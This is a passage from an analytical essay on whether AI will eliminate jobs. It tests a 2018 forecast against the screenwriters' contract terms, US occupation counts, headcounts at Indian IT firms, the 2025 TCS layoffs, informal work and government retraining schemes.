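The example also fixes output at 100 units. If AI halves the labour in each unit, the price may fall, and if customers then buy 200 units, the employer needs all hundred workers again. Patnaik replies that dismissed workers have less to spend, so firms have no reason to expand. He thinks Europe escaped mass unemployment in the nineteenth century because some 50 million people emigrated and because its factories sold to colonies such as India, where their goods put local craftsmen out of work. He is right that the lost jobs may be in another country, but he assumes the disputed point that neither lower prices nor new investment makes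 up for the missing wages.

Sampath argues mainly against the economist David Ricardo, whom he presents as believing that machinery creates more jobs in the long run. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, reads Ricardo differently. Ricardo was optimistic at first but came to think that workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error". On Liu's reading, he took permanent technological unemployment seriously and thought that displaced workers might depend on the rich hiring more servants or the state going to war.

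Marx was less worried than Sampath about a world without jobs. Liu explains that in Marx's theory, displaced workers' wages fall so low that employers find new uses for them and have less reason to buy more machines. Work therefore continues, but on worse terms. The new jobs may also go to other people, so a hiring boom in data centres may do little for a fifty-year-old translator. Sampath borrows Marx's vocabulary, but Resnikoff is closer to Marx on whether work will disappear.

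Low wages, which Marx thought slowed automation, may do less to slow AI, however. A weaver could underbid an expensive loom, at least for a while, by accepting a miserable wage. A generated picture costs so little that no illustrator could charge less and still earn a living, even in a low-wage country.

### What the screenwriters won

Hollywood's screenwriters had more bargaining power than most creative workers because their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), negotiates one agreement with all the big studios. AI was among the main issues when they went on strike in 2023. August (2023), a member of the union's negotiating committee, described its demands in *My history with AI*. The union wanted AI-generated text not to count as "literary material" or "source material", terms that govern pay and credit under the contract, and it wanted studios not to feed writers' scripts into software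 to generate new versions.

The writers won the first demand. WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the union's eastern branch, explains that a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay must treat her as the first writer and cannot pay her the fee for a rewrite. This directly addresses the mechanism Resnikoff described, since a studio saves much less by turning a writer into a finisher if the finisher costs as much as a writer. Studios must also tell writers when material they supply comes from AI. They cannot require writers to use AI, but a writer may choose to use it if the company agrees.

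The union did not win a ban on training and only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already forbids it. Resnikoff told Checa that the writers had been courageous to draw a line and had come away with "a half measure".

The latest contract, which members ratified in April 2026 with 90% in favour, goes slightly further. According to the summary by the WGA (2026), it keeps the 2023 protections and also requires companies to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system to create outputs. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers, but the summary doesn't include a right to be paid or to refuse.

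The AI terms also do not require studios to hire writers. They protect what a job pays once it exists, but the union says there are fewer jobs because the industry has contracted. The agreement runs until 1 May 2030, so the writers have fixed their terms for four years, although AI technology changed a great deal in the three years before the agreement.

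## The forecast of lost service jobs, tested on India

In his 2018 column in The Hindu, Sampath wrote that AI was "set to eliminate thousands of skilled jobs in the services sector". His examples were paralegals, sales executives, drivers and radiologists. When factories automated in the twentieth century, a boom in services made up for the lost jobs, but he did not expect AI to create many jobs in any new sector.

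The forecast of lost jobs is very modest, because a few thousand is a tiny share of the world's more than three billion workers and Sampath gave no date. The claim about absorption is much bolder, because it implies that people who lose these jobs will stay out of work or settle for something worse.

### Four occupations, eight years on

The forecast is easiest to check in the United States, which publishes detailed counts of occupations. Between 2018 and 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of paralegals and legal assistants rose from about 326,000 to 376,000, and its count of heavy-truck drivers rose from just under 2 million to about 2.2 million. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, nine years after Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Sales executives are harder to count, because the title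 can mean anything from a junior salesperson (its usual sense in India) to a head of department.

Sampath's examples had not come true by then, for different reasons. Software reads many kinds of scan well, but radiologists also advise other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses, and doctors keep ordering more scans. Robotaxis already carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Politics may delay them longer in India, where the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2023 that he would never allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs.

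Paralegals are the least reassuring case. The count stops in 2024, before AI agents could do much legal work unaided, and the Bureau now expects almost no growth in the occupation by 2034, compared with the 12% ten-year growth it forecast in 2018. Sampath's forecast may still prove right, but later than he expected.

### New work, or a basic income

The best argument against Sampath's claim about absorption is that people have always been bad at imagining future jobs. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Nobody in 1940 could have listed them, so our failure to name the next big employer is weak evidence that there won't be one. Displaced workers also may not need a new sector if existing ones, such as nursing and construction, expand.

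The problem with this argument is that earlier machines left other kinds of work for people to do. A factory worker's daughter could get an office job because no machine could write a letter or calm an angry customer. AI models can now do both, and they may also learn whatever new office work appears. If so, the safest new jobs would be those that require manual work or a human presence, and many of those pay badly.

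Sampath writes that the lack of new jobs is why "tech tycoons such as Elon Musk" advocate a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, employed or not. Workers without wages have less to spend, as Patnaik pointed out, so companies lose customers. A basic income would replace some of that spending.

Sampath reports the basic income proposal without endorsing it. His own remedy is to make companies pay for data. A basic income could leave the ownership of data and AI unchanged, so people living on one might still be like the well-fed sheep on his digital farm.

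It would also be expensive in India. Paying ₹1,000 a month (about $10.50) to 1.4 billion people would cost ₹16.8 trillion a year, roughly a third of the central government's budget for 2025–26. The monthly payment would help a very poor family but would be far less than an engineer's salary.

### Counting India's software workers

India's software and outsourcing firms sell much of the office work that AI does best, so if Sampath's forecast is right, job losses should show up there. The industry employed 5.67 million people in March 2025 and has historically hired most of the country's engineers, according to Reuters' *India tech giant TCS layoffs herald AI shakeup* (2025).

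NDTV's *Age Of The Pink Slip*, an opinion piece by the policy adviser Subimal Bhattacharjee, seems to support the forecast. He writes that India's four biggest IT firms, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro, lost a net 9,100 people in April to June 2026, after adding 22,622 in the same months of 2025. The companies' own figures contradict both numbers.

TCS (2026) reported 593,798 staff at the end of June 2026, up from 584,519 in March. Infosys' *Fact Sheet* (2026) shows a fall of 532 staff, and HCLTech (2026) reported a fall of 3,292. Wipro gained 888 people, according to Outlook Business' *Infosys headcount falls by 532 employees in Jun quarter* (2026).

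TCS had 613,069 staff in June 2025, according to its *Tata Consultancy Services declares Q1 FY26 results* (2025), about 5,090 more than in March. Infosys added 210, according to Telangana Today's *Infosys net profit up 8.7 per cent to Rs 6,921 crore*, and Wipro lost 114, according to Malvania's *Headcount dips in Q1 as attrition surges* (2025). SightsIn Plus reported 223,151 staff at HCLTech, 269 fewer than the March figure implied by the annual results of HCLTech (2026).

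| | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | June 2025 to June 2026 | Staff in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | +5,090 | +9,279 | −19,271 | 593,798 |
| Infosys | +210 | −532 | +4,274 | 328,062 |
| HCLTech | −269 | −3,292 | +738 | 223,889 |
| Wipro | −114 | +888 | +9,812 | 243,044 |
| **Total** | **+4,917** | **+6,343** | **−4,447** | **1,388,793** |

The four firms therefore grew by about 6,300 people in the quarter when Bhattacharjee says they shrank by 9,100. Their growth a year earlier was less than 25% of the figure he gives. Over the whole year they shrank by 0.3%, entirely because of TCS. The other three grew by nearly 15,000, although part of Wipro's growth probably came from buying a business with several thousand staff.

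More recent figures are better still. The top five firms, which include Tech Mahindra, added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). But TCS accounted for 13,537 of them, according to Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), and it still had about 15,000 fewer staff than in June 2025.

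AI can change the business without reducing headcount if each worker brings in more revenue. Bhattacharjee cites figures from Nasscom, the industry body, showing that the sector's revenue grew about 6% in the year to March 2026, while its headcount grew only 2.3%. But Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that hiring at the five biggest companies still roughly follows revenue, and that both are growing slowly.

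Vasu told Reuters in August 2025 that 400,000 to 500,000 people in the industry were at risk of being laid off within two to three years. Headcount totals have not shown losses on that scale so far, but they could hide layoffs, because a company can dismiss experienced staff and hire graduates in the same month.

### Why TCS cut 12,000 jobs

On 27 July 2025 TCS said it would cut 2% of its workforce, about 12,200 people, mostly in middle and senior positions. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, denied that AI productivity was the reason or that the company needed fewer people. He blamed "a skill mismatch" and failures to find suitable projects for people, according to Reuters' *India's new IT playbook begins with layoffs* (2025). TCS had also tightened its rules on "the bench", where staff wait between projects, so that people who waited too long could lose their jobs, according to The Economic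 Times' *Future Ready or Ruthless*.

Weak demand is an obvious rival explanation, but its effects are hard to separate from those of AI. Clients worried about inflation and American tariffs were postponing projects and asking for lower prices. The Jefferies analyst Akshat Agarwal noted that they were also asking for productivity benefits, partly because of AI, which meant the same work with fewer employees or more work with the same number. In the accounts, a price cut made because AI speeds up the work looks the same as one made because the client is short of money.

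Earlier overhiring explains less, because many of the more than 140,000 people TCS added in the two years to March 2022 were new graduates, while the cuts fell mainly on people with long careers. Zerodha's *TCS layoffs and the ghosts of past*, a stockbroker's newsletter, points out that Infosys, HCLTech and Tech Mahindra had made no cuts on this scale. Those companies had access to much the same AI and faced the same nervous clients. AI probably made it easier to do without testers and managers with little technical knowledge, but the size and timing of the cuts look like TCS's own decision.

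### How many people did TCS push out?

TCS's headcount fell by 19,755 in July to September 2025. Bloomberg's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025) noted that this included people who left voluntarily. TCS's head of human resources said that layoffs had affected only about 6,000 people. Three unions disputed this figure in a joint statement, reported in The News Minute's *‘Halt illegal retrenchments by TCS’* (2025). They added the 18,500 people TCS had hired that quarter to the net fall and concluded that it had let more than 38,000 people go.

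The unions counted every resignation as a dismissal. Attrition at TCS was running at about 13% a year, or roughly 20,000 people a quarter, so about half of the 38,000 departures would have been normal.

But the company's version is hard to believe too. If only 6,000 people left involuntarily, some 32,000 chose to resign within three months, and TCS's attrition rate over the previous twelve months should have jumped, but it fell from 13.8% to 13.3%. Subtracting 20,000 ordinary resignations from the total of about 38,000 departures leaves about 18,000, three times the number TCS admitted to. This rough estimate assumes that the attrition rate counts only voluntary leavers and covers all the staff in the headcount. Still, it fits the unions' allegation that managers pressed people to resign, in some cases after taking away their phones so they could not record the meeting.

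The unions mostly took their case to the government. Another union, NITES, had already asked the labour minister in July to stop the terminations and have TCS reinstate the workers, according to Daily Excelsior's *NITES writes to Labour Minister; says layoffs at TCS unethical*. Rahman (2025) reported in *Unions demand legal action against Tata Consultancy Services over mass layoffs* that the Karnataka union KITU filed an industrial dispute and the large federation CITU called for demonstrations at TCS offices on 19 August.

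The unions argued that TCS had broken the Industrial Disputes Act by making mass layoffs without government permission. But the Act required permission only at factories, mines and plantations, not at software offices, and its definition of a "workman" excluded most managers.

The unions also had few members. UNITE, the union in Tamil Nadu, had about 300, of whom 50 to 60 worked at TCS, according to People Matters. Sixty workers can do little to disrupt a company of 600,000, whereas Hollywood's screenwriters could stop production by refusing to write.

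### Which workers the firms still want

In October 2026 the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, published the white paper *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*. It recommends studying individual tasks instead of asking whether whole occupations will survive, according to webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026). AI could take over much of the routine work that juniors do in software, outsourcing, finance and professional services. Each task is worth little on its own, but beginners learn the judgement a senior job requires by doing many of them.

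Suppose a new tester used to spend two years hunting for simple bugs, and software now finds them in seconds. The company saves two years of dull work, but in 2030 it may have nobody with the experience to tell when the software has missed something serious. A company has little reason to train testers if a rival can hire them away.

However, recent hiring at the big firms does not show juniors losing out. TCS had made 25,000 graduate offers for the year, and around 24,000 graduates had joined by September 2026. Infosys planned to take 20,000. Wipro was the exception. It hired only 1,000 graduates from campuses in the first half of its year, though it planned to catch up. Neeti Sharma of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital told Business Standard that layoffs exceeded replacement hiring among people with five to twelve years' experience, especially in manual testing, maintenance and technical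 support. A graduate with an AI assistant may be able to do much of that work for a fraction of the salary.

Sharma also said that hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16% a year, although IT hiring overall had fallen by 3%. If those roles made up a fifth of all hiring, a share chosen only for illustration, the rest must have fallen by almost 8%. New work is appearing, as Sampath's critics would expect, but too little to offset the decline elsewhere, and a laid-off tester may not qualify for it.

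An International Monetary Fund (IMF) study of 19 Asian countries found the same split, using more than 40 million observations to examine what has changed since ChatGPT's release in 2022. Hiring has fallen in the jobs that AI affects, while opportunities have grown for people who know how to use AI, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Slower hiring hurts people looking for work without causing layoffs, so job-cut announcements understate the damage.

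The IIT Madras paper calls for India-specific research on which tasks AI can do and where people remain necessary. This research is needed because the headcounts do not separate testers from cloud engineers.

### Call centres

Call centres are also likely to lose jobs, because language models can already handle many customer questions. Reuters reported in 2025 that India's outsourcing industry was increasingly using AI for customer support.

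One country's job count may not show the jobs lost to automation at first, because companies also move calls between countries. If an American bank automates half its calls and moves the rest from Ohio to Manila, the Philippines gains call-centre jobs even though the world total falls.

That growth would end once the bank had no more calls to move. The International Labour Organization (ILO)'s *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) estimates that 22.9% of jobs in Southeast Asia have some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed group. Exposure measures what the technology could do, not the jobs it has removed, and the ILO finds limited disruption so far.

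### The other 490 million

The software and outsourcing industry employs less than 1% of India's workforce. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, puts the number of informal workers at 490 million in its *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025), and criticizes most discussions of AI for ignoring them.

AI is less likely to replace informal workers directly. Malik and Jain, in *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, find limited risk of displacement in sectors that employ many people at low productivity. Farm labour and street vending require physical work, and wages are so low that automation would save employers little. But informal workers can still lose income when AI displaces the people who pay them. An engineer who loses her job, for example, may let her cook go and put off building a house.

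Many Indian drivers already work under AI. The V. V. Giri National Labour Institute, the labour ministry's research institute, puts India's gig workforce at 12 million in *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on World of Work*. Platforms use AI to match drivers with customers and set prices, which can cut idle time, but the institute also reports that drivers face suppressed wages and algorithmic discrimination. Sampath expected AI to eliminate drivers' jobs, but in India it has so far been more likely to set their fares.

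Informal work also complicates his claim about absorption. Few Indians can afford to be unemployed for long, so someone who loses a job may help in a relative's shop or go back to the family farm, and the statistics then count her as employed. In *India's Jobs in Transition*, Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used the national labour force survey to show that employment grew from 2018 to 2025, but largely through self-employment in agriculture and low-skill jobs in other sectors.

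AI did not cause most of that growth, which includes the pandemic years. But the growth shows that a displaced worker in India can find other work without finding anything like the job she lost. This makes Sampath's pessimism more plausible than the employment total suggests.

### Can retraining fill the gap?

The Indian government rejects that pessimism. At the AI summit in Paris in 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that "work does not disappear due to technology, only its nature changes", and called for investment in new skills. *Impact of AI on White Collar Indian Work* (Rajmohan, 2025) quotes the government's Economic Survey for 2024–25 as saying that forecasts of AI's effect on jobs might prove much too high.

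Retraining makes sense if the new jobs exist and workers lack only the skills. The growth of AI and cloud hiring is some evidence for this, as is the labour institute's figure of a 53% shortfall in AI talent by 2026. FutureSkills PRIME, a scheme run by the IT ministry with Nasscom, has more than 2.5 million registered learners, according to Bhattacharjee. The government is also rewriting the undergraduate AI syllabus.

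However, registrations are a poor measure of employment. TCS had trained more than 550,000 employees in AI, many of them only at a basic level, according to Business Today's *TCS slashing jobs this year* (2025), and it still cut 12,200 jobs, giving mismatched skills as the reason. A better measure would be how many laid-off workers who finish a course have a job a year later, and how their new pay compares with their old salary.

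Even a good retraining course takes months, and a 45-year-old with a home loan needs an income in the meantime. The IMF's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia's Economies* (2025) recommends combining retraining with social safety nets, and notes that Asia's emerging economies have relatively few jobs in which AI complements the worker. If that remains true, India could retrain its displaced engineers well and still leave many of them competing for the same few openings.
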